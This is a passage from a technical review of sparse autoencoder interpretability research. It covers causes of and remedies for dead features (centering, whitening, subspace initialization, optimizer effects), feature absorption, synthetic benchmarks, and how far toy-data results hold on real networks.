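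Centering made little difference to trained SAEs on the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. The offset account predicts this for networks with low γ, but the evidence is weak because these SAEs had hardly any dead features even without centering. Untrained SAEs on these networks are more informative. Centering reduced the initial death rate from 32.7% to zero in layer 11 of GPT-2, and from 10.3% to zero in layer 18 of Pythia-410M. So even these networks have offsets that kill some features before training.

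Simon and colleagues report that centering eliminates "outlier-induced death" in every network they tested. This is true almost by definition, because they attribute any deaths that remain after centering to other causes. The more informative result is that so few features still die after centering in most of the networks.

### Whether the extra features are useful

A lower death rate doesn't guarantee a better SAE. Rescaling every ESM3 activation to the same length cut dead features on layer 24 to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the ordinary SAE, in which 75% of features were dead.

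For this test, Simon and colleagues used 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as captured if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's instances that the feature detects), and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Dictionary size | Concepts captured, ordinary SAE | Concepts captured, centered SAE |
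|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 concepts, while an ordinary SAE four times as large captured only 73. This is probably because the ordinary SAE had fewer live features than the centered one. In a related test on ESM3, only about 1,400 of an ordinary SAE's 8,192 features were alive. That SAE used $k = 64$, while the concept test used $k = 16$, which probably leaves even fewer alive.

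The test measures how many known concepts have a good detector somewhere in the dictionary. It doesn't measure whether the other features are meaningful, and it can't count concepts that biologists haven't annotated.

Another test uses a separate network to score how similar a feature's top-activating inputs are to one another. A high score suggests that the feature is monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single concept. On ESM3, centering about doubled the number of features scoring above 0.5. The number with any score above zero more than tripled, from roughly 1,500 to 5,000, so the share of these scoring above 0.5 fell. Simon and colleagues conclude that the surviving features are more monosemantic. Centering did produce more high-scoring features, but this isn't evidence that a typical live feature got better.

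### When subtracting the mean makes things worse

So far "centering" has meant starting the bias at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The ordinary mean is nearly the same point in 15 of the 19 networks, but it can be a bad choice in the other four. For each network, the table gives the share of features dead before training in the layer where the choice between median and mean matters most.

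| Network and layer | No centering | Centered on the mean | Centered on the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

These networks have a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, which pull the mean away from most tokens. Suppose 990 of 1,000 tokens have values near zero in some coordinate, and the other ten have a value of 1,000. The mean is about 10. Subtracting it gives the 990 ordinary tokens a value of about −10, so they now share an offset they didn't have before.

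The geometric median avoids this because each token pulls on it equally hard at any distance, so ten tokens can't outweigh 990. With the mean, a token's pull grows with its distance. Simon and colleagues found that trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, work about as well as the geometric median on these networks.

The failure of mean subtraction supports the offset account. For most tokens in the two layers of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean only adds a constant to the real activations, and many more features die. The failure also makes the account more precise, because features die when the starting bias is far from the *typical* token. Toy data can't separate the typical token from the average one, because its mean and geometric median nearly coincide. Someone who had tested centering only on toy data could reasonably have recommended subtracting the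 mean, which would have killed more features in ModernBERT.

### Too few directions for the features to share

Centering failed on the middle layer of only one network, the genome model Evo1. Before centering, 17% of its features were dead-by-ReLU and another 79% were positive on some inputs but never in the top 64. After centering, no features were dead-by-ReLU, but 73% were still dead because they never reached the top 64.

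The remaining deaths occur because Evo1's variance is concentrated in four directions, its top principal components. Principal components are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much of the variance each one accounts for.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the variance lies along one direction. Each feature's pre-activation is then the input's position along that direction multiplied by a fixed number, which depends on how well the feature lines up with the direction. The same 64 features have the largest pre-activations on every input with a positive position. On every input with a negative position, the largest belong to the 64 features that point most strongly the other way. Only 128 of the 8,192 features ever fire. The other 98.4% are dead, even though each has a positive pre-activation on about half the inputs.

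With four directions, more features can outcompete the others on some inputs, so more survive. In Evo1, the median variance of pre-activations was 2.9 times as large for live features as for dead ones. But a feature with fairly large variance can still be dead if it follows the same pattern as a stronger feature, because the two peak on the same inputs.

Training helped only a little, and about 58% of Evo1's features were still dead at the end. The collapse that revived dead features on toy data depends on an offset, which centering had already removed from Evo1's data. The toy data couldn't have produced this failure because its variance is evenly spread.

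Simon and colleagues measure the concentration with the effective rank. They divide each component's variance by the total, compute the entropy of these shares and exponentiate it. Four components with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. Evo1's is about 3, or 0.07% of its number of dimensions. They advise that centering leaves substantial death when the figure is below about 2%, but their own results are more mixed. Eight of the layers in their list fall below 2%:

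| Network and layer | Effective rank as a share of dimensions | Dead at the start, no centering | Dead at the start, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44% | 59.5% | 22.6% |
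| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | 1.85% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

Three of the eight layers with an effective rank below 2% have almost no dead features after centering. None of the listed layers above 2% has more than 1% dead features. A low effective rank therefore looks like a warning sign rather than a reliable predictor of dead features.

### What whitening does and what it costs

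Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each coordinate is one principal component, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This makes the variance equal in every direction, so features gain no advantage from the direction they align with. The share of features dead before training fell to zero in every network tested.

Simon and colleagues also whitened Evo1's activations to varying degrees by replacing each component's variance $\lambda$ with $\lambda^{1-\alpha}$, so that $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ makes all the variances equal. As $\alpha$ increased, the death rate fell steadily from 73% to zero at $\alpha \approx 0.6$. A direction that started with 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much at that point, so features can avoid dying even when the variances are fairly unequal. The experiment is much like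 the toy sweep over γ, but with activations from a real network.

Dividing each original coordinate by its own standard deviation worked less well and left 49% of features dead. The dominant directions in Evo1 span many coordinates, and this simpler method doesn't remove the correlations between those coordinates.

The usual drawback of whitening is that it changes the SAE's reconstruction target. An error in a direction that had a thousandth of the original variance now counts as much as an error in a dominant direction. If the low-variance directions are mostly noise, the SAE uses features to represent that noise.

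*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) describes a version that should avoid part of this drawback. Its SAE encodes whitened activations but converts the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the error. Simon and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that reweighting the loss improves features. That seems to be a misreading, because an error computed in the original coordinates isn't reweighted.

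Sarawatula and Klindt tested middle layers of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. With whitening, the share of variance that the SAEs explained fell by about 5%, and a score for how well the language model still predicts text from the reconstructed activations fell by 2–3%.

In return, whitening made the best single feature a better classifier. For TopK SAEs, average accuracy over 35 yes-or-no tasks rose from 0.754 to 0.809, but results did not change significantly on two tests of whether removing selected features affects only the intended concept. ReLU SAEs improved on all three measures. One of their scores rose by 372%, but only from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the 0.141 that a TopK SAE scored without whitening.

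None of the study's five measures covers dead features, so these results don't show how much whitening helps with them. Whitening also includes subtracting the mean, and the experiments didn't test that step alone, so some of the gain might come from removing an offset.

### Starting features in the directions that vary

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) propose a fix that does not change the activations. They studied attention outputs, which a transformer layer's attention step adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, these outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream.

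Those percentages aren't comparable with Evo1's 0.07%, because Wang and colleagues calculate effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances. For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 using singular values and 1.06 using variances. Even allowing for this difference, attention outputs are far less concentrated than Evo1's activations.

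Active Subspace Initialization (ASI) finds the directions in which the activations vary most, typically the top 768 of 4,096. It then removes everything outside those directions from each feature's random starting weights. In an SAE with 32,768 features and $k = 50$, ASI reduced the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4, while AuxK left 55. With a million features, ASI alone left more features dead than AuxK, though it reconstructed the activations better. Combining ASI with a different optimizer, SparseAdam, left under 1% dead, compared with 87% for the ordinary SAE.

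ASI clearly works on these activations, but it's less clear that low rank killed the features. Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause in their conclusion, but in their discussion they call the causal mechanism "unresolved". Some of their results are hard to explain by rank alone. With 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, 46% of features were dead on the residual stream at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23, even though the two layers had almost identical effective ranks (3,611 and 3,634).

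An offset could be involved. Wang and colleagues start their SAEs with zero biases, and they subtract the mean before measuring effective rank, so the measurement can't detect an offset. ASI might work partly by reducing one. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant has little variance, so ASI would remove most of it from the encoder rows, which would shrink the shift. Wang and colleagues don't report γ, so their results don't show whether this matters in practice. Training an SAE with ordinary random features and a centered bias on the same attention outputs would separate the two explanations.

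ASI doesn't solve the problem on Evo1, because keeping the top 768 directions also keeps the four that dominate, and the same features are still the ones that activate. Simon and colleagues got low death rates only by keeping one or two directions, which makes every feature start on the same line or in the same plane. Most features then stay alive, but there is little point in having 8,192 of them.

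### Deaths that begin during training

Some features start alive and die later. Simon and colleagues trained centered ReLU SAEs on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion with four strengths of the L1 penalty. At the highest, 0.1, the share of dead features rose from zero to about 80% during training. The penalty pushes every active feature down equally hard, whatever its value, so a feature that contributes little to the reconstruction can end up below zero before the ReLU on all inputs.

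Ghost gradients helped with some of these deaths but not with those caused by an offset. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential function is the cause. At a pre-activation of −24, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, its value is about 0.00000000004, which is far too small to train the feature.

High learning rates may also kill features in a centered SAE, but the evidence for this is the toy sweep with the contradictory caption.

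Low rank and deaths during training could both help explain why Gao and colleagues lost so many features despite centering. Sparsity pressure is unlikely to kill many features in the default toy experiments, because $k$ matches the true number of active features. But on real activations from the layer 15 residual stream, Wang and colleagues found that 46% of 32,768 features were dead with $k = 32$, 8% with $k = 64$ and 0.1% with $k = 128$.

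Training can also undo the benefit of a good initialization. ASI stopped helping when Wang and colleagues began training with a large $k$ and then lowered it. They saw the same loss in JumpReLU SAEs that started with many active features, and found that the features drifted out of the high-variance directions before the SAE became sparse.

The optimizer can cause deaths too. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023), a study of networks inspired by the cerebellum, traced some dead neurons to stale momentum. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses their ratio to set the size of each step. When a feature stops firing, the average gradient takes about ten steps to fade and keeps moving the weights in the same direction until then, so a feature that has just fallen below zero can sink further.

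A long period of inactivity creates a different problem. While a feature is inactive its gradients are zero, so Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square both shrink toward zero, although Wang and colleagues describe momentum as accumulating. Adam divides by the square root of the second average. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the first gradient after a long inactive period therefore produces a step about three times the learning rate, whereas steady gradients produce a step about equal to it. The larger step can make the feature inactive again. SparseAdam prevents this by updating a feature's averages only when its gradient is nonzero.

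Rare concepts should make stale momentum more common. In the toy data, each true feature appears about 200 times in every batch of 4,096, so a learned feature that matches one is never silent for long. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would be absent from about 250 batches in a row. Stale momentum might still affect the toy results, because features that enter the top $k$ after the early collapse have been silent for up to 100,000 steps. Their first updates should be unusually large and could contribute to collateral death. Repeating the toy runs with SparseAdam would test this.

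A death rate means little without the sparsity, as the JumpReLU SAEs show. Centering reduced their dead features from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion. It also reached zero on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but only with more than 640 features active on each input, over ten times the target of 64. AlphaFold3's activations have 384 coordinates, so its SAE used more active features for each activation than the activation has coordinates.

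## Other artificial datasets and whether their results held on language models

Researchers have also used artificial activations to study SAE problems other than a large offset, and several then tested their results on language models. How well those results held up helps us judge how far to trust toy evidence about dead features. A toy result that researchers later confirm on a language model is a successful prediction. If the language-model finding came first, a toy dataset that reproduces it is weaker evidence, because the experimenter already knew what result the dataset had to produce.

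### Recovering planted features

In 2022 nobody knew whether a simple autoencoder could find the true features in a network's activations. Conjecture tested this by training an autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on artificial data built from 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The data had no constant offset.

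The sparse autoencoder recovered almost all the planted features. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. It recovered the features over nearly a tenfold range of penalty strengths, and with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the set of true features.

Almost no features died when the dictionary was no larger than the number of true features. They began to die when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Conjecture hoped to apply this finding to language models, where the number of true features is unknown, by looking for the settings at which features start to die.

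The hope wasn't met on the small language model that Conjecture trained to test it. No features died in the model's second layer, even with the largest dictionaries. The researchers took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model represented more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. In a later comment, the report's author regretted giving the number, because many readers had taken it too seriously. The author also suspected that the training on language-model data had been too short.

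The author also said that dividing the L1 penalty by the number of features in the dictionary was a mistake. At the same setting, the penalty pushed each feature in a dictionary ten times as large toward zero only a tenth as strongly, which probably reduced the number of dead features in large dictionaries.

The autoencoder itself did work on language models. Two papers from 2023, one of them by Bricken and colleagues, applied it or a close variant and found many features that made sense to people. The earlier toy result was therefore a good reason to try the method, but using dead features to choose its settings did not work in the first real test.

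A commenter on the report objected that the planted features all had the same scale. Each active feature had a strength between 0 and 1, and there is no particular reason to expect features in a real network to be so even. The author agreed that there was "no principled reason" for the choice and suggested making some features progressively weaker.

Later artificial datasets have mostly given their features similar strengths. Simon and colleagues draw every feature's strength from one distribution, and in SynthSAEBench the average strength only falls from 5 to 4 across the features. This matters for feature death because unequal strengths concentrate the variance in a few features. If four planted features were 100 times as strong as the others, they would account for nearly all the variance, and the data would resemble the activations of Evo1, where most autoencoder features stayed dead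 after centering.

A follow-up to Conjecture's work used similar toy data to test whether SAEs train faster if their features start out pointing at data samples. In one setting, a variant that also tried to pick out rare features reached near-perfect recovery about 10% sooner than the usual random start. The experimenter warned that some results were odd and inconclusive, and tested the idea only on 128-dimensional toy data. Those data had no large offset. A large offset would have made all the features start out nearly parallel to the mean.

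### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a language model first and toy data afterwards. They searched Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models, for features that detect a word's first letter. This is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word.

One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that direction. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

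This is called feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. Someone who looked only at examples where the general feature fires would conclude that it detects every word starting with S, when it actually misses some of them.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* uses a toy experiment to test the hypothesis that absorption happens when one concept always comes with another. The researchers couldn't test this on a language model because they couldn't change which letter a word like "short" starts with. The toy data has four true features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, so their directions don't overlap. One feature, the parent, is active in 25% of samples, and each of the others is active in 5%. Every active feature has a strength of 1.

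The SAE had four features and an L1 penalty. When the true features were independent, it learned all four perfectly. The experimenters then let one of the rarer features, the child, occur only together with the parent, while keeping it in 5% of samples. The SAE still learned the two unrelated features perfectly, but it no longer separated the parent from the child:

| True features present | What a correct SAE would do | What the trained SAE did |
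|---|---|---|
| Parent only | Parent's feature fires at 1 | Parent's feature fires at 0.99 |
| Parent and child | Both features fire at 1 | Child's feature fires alone at 1.42 |

The penalty explains the second row. It is proportional to the sum of the feature values, which is 2 when the parent and child features both fire at 1. But the SAE can also learn a single feature that points halfway between the parent and the child. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √2, so this feature reconstructs the activation exactly by firing at about 1.41. This wrong solution is as accurate as the correct one and has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

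The effect was weaker in less extreme versions of the recipe. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its feature sometimes fired weakly alongside the child's instead of not firing at all. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's feature still fired at 0.61 on samples that contained both, but a penalty four times as strong stopped it from firing.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published SAEs and some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The toy experiment isolated a cause by changing only whether the child could occur alone. Its result probably also applies to language models, because the argument from the penalty doesn't depend on having four features or 50 dimensions.

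In the toy example, absorption doesn't kill the parent's feature, which still fires in 20% of samples instead of 25%. But if a parent always occurred with at least one of its children, absorption could stop the parent's feature from ever firing, a cause of death unrelated to any offset. The toy experiments on absorption don't include this case, and the features in Simon and colleagues' toy data have no parents or children.

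### Toy remedies that failed on language models

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder weights to differ, because the parent's encoder row learns to exclude the child while its decoder column still points along the parent. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tries an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights (a tied SAE). The tied SAE recovered all the true features, even in a harder version with ten features in nine dimensions.

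In *Broken Latents*, the same researchers then trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found similar problems. They went back to toy data to find out why. The SAE in their original experiments had exactly as many features as there were true ones, but in the new experiment it had five features for 20 true ones. Two of the features it learned always occurred with a third that it had no room for, and the tied SAE mixed part of the third into both.

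The remedy may have failed because an SAE for a language model probably also has too few features. The size of the dictionary turned out to matter a lot, although the first post had called most of its design choices arbitrary and predicted that its conclusions would hold with different ones. Simon and colleagues' default toy setup also has as many learned features as true ones, with 100 of each.

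The researchers next penalized features for firing weakly, because the mixed features fired strongly for one true feature and weakly for another. In toy data the penalty gave clean features again, although in one version the SAE left out the parent feature. The researchers have struggled to make the penalty work on language models. They suspect that strong and weak firings overlap there, which would leave no clear threshold between them.

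*Broken Latents* also includes a case in which dead features are the right outcome. The toy data had four true features and the SAE had eight, so in a perfect SAE four would die. In the ordinary SAE, only two died. Of the other two spare features, one was a duplicate and one combined two true features. The tied SAE learned the true features perfectly and all four spare ones died, so the better SAE had the higher death rate. An earlier post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, had argued from a toy model with two hidden dimensions that SAEs learn combinations of true features.

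The documentation for SAELens treats a large number of dead features on synthetic data as a sign of capacity problems. That is reasonable when the SAE has as many features as the data, but not when it has more. An experimenter using toy data knows which case applies, but one studying a language model can't tell from a count of dead features how many were surplus and how many the SAE should have kept.

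### Five language-model findings in SynthSAEBench

The earlier toy datasets are small, and most isolate one property of real data. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combined several properties at a larger scale. Of its 16,384 planted features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with four children per parent, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. The remaining features have no parents or children. An average sample has 34 active features. Each SAE has only 4,096 features, deliberately too few to represent all the planted ones. A similar shortage may explain why tied SAEs failed on Gemma.

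The researchers trained five types of SAE: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK rule to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others. Matryoshka SAEs also use BatchTopK, but they are additionally trained to reconstruct the input from just their first 128, 512 or 2,048 features, which encourages them to learn general concepts first. Matching Pursuit SAEs select features one at a time and subtract each feature's contribution before selecting the next.

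The results reproduced five findings that researchers had already made on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs learn the best features despite reconstructing poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but learn poor features.
- SAE features detect concepts less accurately than probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled examples.
- Raising L0 makes features miss fewer occurrences of a concept but fire wrongly more often.
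- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

All five were known in advance, so none was a prediction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could have adjusted the recipe until the results matched. However, when they varied the correlations, firing rates, firing strengths and depth of the hierarchy, the same SAE types remained the best, which makes it less likely that the match depends on a lucky choice of settings.

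The comparison with probes is the most informative of the five. The best SAE, a Matryoshka, detected planted features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for the probes. Every planted feature is a single direction, so the gap can't be due to concepts that aren't single directions, which an SAE couldn't represent properly. A similar gap on a language model could have that explanation.

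The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the researchers chose each probe's decision threshold to maximize its F1 but counted an SAE feature as firing at any value above zero. Tuning the SAE features' thresholds the same way might close part of the gap.

SynthSAEBench also suggests why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct so well without learning good features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of planted features fixed, which made the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed less well, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but matched the planted features less closely. They seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations accurately from the wrong features.

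Here the toy data suggest an explanation for the language-model finding. Confirming it on a language model would be hard, because researchers don't know the model's true features and can't change how much those features overlap.

### Dead features without a large offset

SAEs on SynthSAEBench also have dead features, even though the benchmark's constant offset is tiny. The planted features add to the mean because they are never negative, but a rough estimate puts the mean's length at only about 5 and γ at about 0.2. This is about the same as in Simon and colleagues' toy data with no offset, where the formula predicts no dead-by-ReLU features.

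Whether features died depended on the type of SAE and on L0:

| SAE type | Dead features on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | None in any setting |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | No problem if the penalty increases gradually early in training |
| JumpReLU | Few, after tuning for synthetic data |
| BatchTopK | More at an L0 of 15 |
| Matryoshka | The most at low L0 |

These results rule out a large offset as the only cause of dead features. This is consistent with Simon and colleagues, who also found other causes, including the low effective rank of Evo1's activations. Evo1 is an unusual network, so its dead features could have been specific to it, but SynthSAEBench shows that features can also die in data with 16,384 planted directions and almost no offset, where no small group of directions was designed to dominate.

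Features probably die partly because they compete for a limited number of active slots. An average sample has more than twice as many active planted features as an SAE with an L0 of 15 can fire. Earlier language-model results from Wang and colleagues also suggest this, since raising $k$ nearly eliminated dead features.

Too few places can't fully explain the dead features, though. If all 4,096 features shared the places equally at an L0 of 15, each would fire about 3,700 times in the million samples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used to count dead features. They found that the features they had counted as dead still fired very occasionally, and they suggest that training had settled into a poor solution that small changes couldn't improve.

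The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had these dead features despite an auxiliary loss like AuxK. As Simon and colleagues apply it, AuxK can't help features stuck below zero. Few features should start below zero with so little offset, but training could have pushed some there later.

There is better evidence for another problem with the auxiliary loss, at least in Matryoshka SAEs. The standard version trains a dead feature on the error left by the whole SAE, but a dead feature among the first 128 has to reduce the much larger error left by those 128 alone. When the researchers computed the loss separately for each group, fewer features died, but some still did.

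Matching Pursuit may avoid dead features because it subtracts a strong feature's contribution before choosing the next one. The strong feature then has little advantage in the next round, so others can fire. The same step might also help with a large offset, because a feature that had learned the mean could remove most of it in the first round. Giving SynthSAEBench a larger constant offset would be an easy way to test this. But Matching Pursuit SAEs also learned some of the worst features in the benchmark, so a dictionary without dead features isn't necessarily a good one.

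### Testing the tests on SAEs of known quality

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judge its SAEs with indirect tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check some of the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. He trained 35 SAEs, the same five types at seven values of L0 each, and compared their test scores with how well they had learned the planted features.

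Three of the tests can run on synthetic data:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only the $k$ most useful SAE features.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the $N$ features that matter most for detecting one concept and checks whether the detection of related concepts survives.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that confuses profession with gender. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when the $N$ features most associated with the irrelevant attribute are removed.

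The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and the SAEs' MCC, the one-to-one measure of how closely learned directions match planted ones. A good test should have a high positive correlation, except in the control row. That row uses planted features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, so its correlation should be near zero.

| Test | Few features | More features | Most features |
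|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, common features (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control with rare features (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP and SCR failed. At the usual setting of N = 10, TPP scores were unrelated to MCC for features that the SAEs should have learned, and at every setting they tracked MCC more closely for features that the SAEs shouldn't have learned. SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the planted features. At large N, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores.

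Sparse probing did best, but it can't rank good SAEs when they all score near the maximum. When the task was to detect single common features with k = 16, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also ignores the decoder, so an SAE with a shuffled decoder gets the same score as the original.

These verdicts might depend on how the synthetic data was generated. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants with different firing rates or strengths, and SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He takes this as a sign that SCR is unreliable. The evidence is weaker than the wide range makes it look, because each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five items, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers a perfect correlation to zero.

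The same study also includes a check that doesn't require knowing the true features, run on a language model. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and repeated the tests during training, assuming that a sensible score should rise as an SAE trains. With 50 or more features removed, the TPP and SCR scores fell in all four SAEs. With 10 removed, SCR also fell in two of them, while sparse probing improved.

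The language model results agree with the overall verdict on all three tests, but not with every detail. Going by MCC alone, a researcher would recommend TPP at N = 500 from the synthetic data, where the correlation is 0.60, but on Gemma the score at that setting fell with training. The synthetic and Gemma results conflict in a similar way for SCR at N = 10. A researcher who had only the synthetic correlations might have kept using both.

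The audit weakens some of the evidence on remedies for dead features. Sarawatula and Klindt judged whitening partly by whether removing selected features affects only the intended concept, which TPP and SCR are meant to measure. Whitening's gains on those measures are therefore weaker evidence than its improvement in how well single features classify, which is closer to sparse probing. But sparse probing uses only the best few features in a dictionary, so an SAE with most of its features dead can still score well if the features needed for the test are alive.

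## How toy demonstrations are over-read

Tied SAEs and Conjecture's use of dead features to choose a dictionary size both worked on toy data and then disappointed on language models. The toy experiments were sound, but people wrongly expected their results to hold for real networks. It's easy to make a similar mistake with the offset experiments.

### From a possible cause to a common one

Toy experiments can show that a cause is enough to kill features, but not how often it operates in real networks. Suppose one experimenter makes toy data in which four directions carry nearly all the variance. Most features die, and whitening revives them. A second adds a large offset to the data and revives the features by centering. A third sets the L1 penalty far too high and prevents the deaths by lowering it. All three fixes would work, because each removes the only problem in its experiment.

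Philosophers of science have discussed this limitation for toy models in general. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish autonomous toy models, which stand on their own, from embedded ones, which belong to a well-confirmed theory. They argue that important autonomous models sometimes give only "how-possibly" understanding, which means they show how something could come about. Embedded models can show how it actually comes about if certain conditions hold, including that the explanation's assumptions are at least approximately true.

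Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model is a standard example of an autonomous model, and *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* also lists it. Its residents only mildly prefer neighbors like themselves, yet they end up in segregated neighborhoods. This shows that mild preferences can segregate a city, but not that they did so in any particular city.

The offset experiments are partly embedded and partly autonomous. Splitting a pre-activation into shift and signal is SAE arithmetic, so it holds for AlphaFold3 as much as for toy data. The formula for the initial death rate also requires roughly normally distributed signals, which most of the surveyed layers have. The toy result about death before training is therefore close to a how-actually explanation. But the result that a centered SAE learns the right features depends on an assumption built into the toy data, that activations are sparse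 sums of fixed directions. If real activations aren't like that, we can't infer much about them from an MMCS of 0.97 on toy data.

Toy data can still help researchers identify which cause is operating, because different causes produce different patterns. In an untrained SAE, a large offset leaves many features dead-by-ReLU, while concentrated variance alone leaves none. Researchers can look for either pattern in a real layer.

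SAE toy data also has an advantage over many toy models in economics and biology. According to *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, toy models contain idealizations that researchers can't remove by the usual methods. But researchers can add heavy tails, correlations or rare features to artificial activations one at a time and see when the result changes.

### From direction to amount

At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features in the toy runs were still dead after two million steps. Both the percentage and the number of steps depend on the toy setup, so they can't be used to forecast what will happen in any network with a γ of 30.

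The initial death rate doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, but recovery time does, because the learning rate limits how fast the bias can move. In the γ = 20 run that trained only the bias, the bias moved about 63 in about 120,000 steps, or roughly 0.0005 per step. At that rate, a toy SAE at γ = 15 would need about 90,000 steps to recover, which is within the 100,000 that Simon and colleagues use by default on real networks.

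Layer 9 of ESM3 also has a γ of about 15, but its mean has a length of about 500. At the pace seen in the toy data, the bias would need nearly a million steps to reach that mean if the whole offset were in one coordinate, or about 300,000 if it were spread evenly over ten. These rough estimates leave out competition from the features, which would slow the bias further. A reader who matched the two cases by γ alone would underestimate the number of steps by a factor of three to ten. For AlphaFold3 the error would be much larger.

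A remedy can also help more on a real model than on toy data. Rescaling every activation to the same length didn't resolve feature death on toy data at γ = 40, but it prevented most of the deaths on layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8. The toy result for feature quality did carry over, since the rescaled SAE learned worse features than the ordinary one in both cases. The toy result for feature death might have been closer to the real one at γ = 8, but Simon and colleagues report it only at γ = 40.

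The toy results have been more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. For example, the toy runs correctly suggested that AlphaFold3, with its much longer mean, would recover more slowly than layer 9 of ESM3. An ordering like this is more likely to hold on a new network than a step count is.

### From planted features to true ones

An experimenter who plants directions naturally calls them the true features and counts anything else the SAE learns as an error. Researchers disagreed about whether this is fair after SAEs learned combinations of features in the toy model with two hidden dimensions mentioned earlier.

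The toy data had four features, which can be thought of as two colors and two shapes. Each sample contained one color and one shape. A small network squeezed the four features into two dimensions, with the two colors at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the result mostly learned the diagonals between the axes. A typical SAE feature therefore stood for a combination such as "red circle", which the experimenters considered a failure.

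A commenter replied that the result looked more like a success. Four directions at right angles can describe the plane equally well at any rotation, and the commenter argued that the SAE's training data contain no information about which rotation the experimenters intended.

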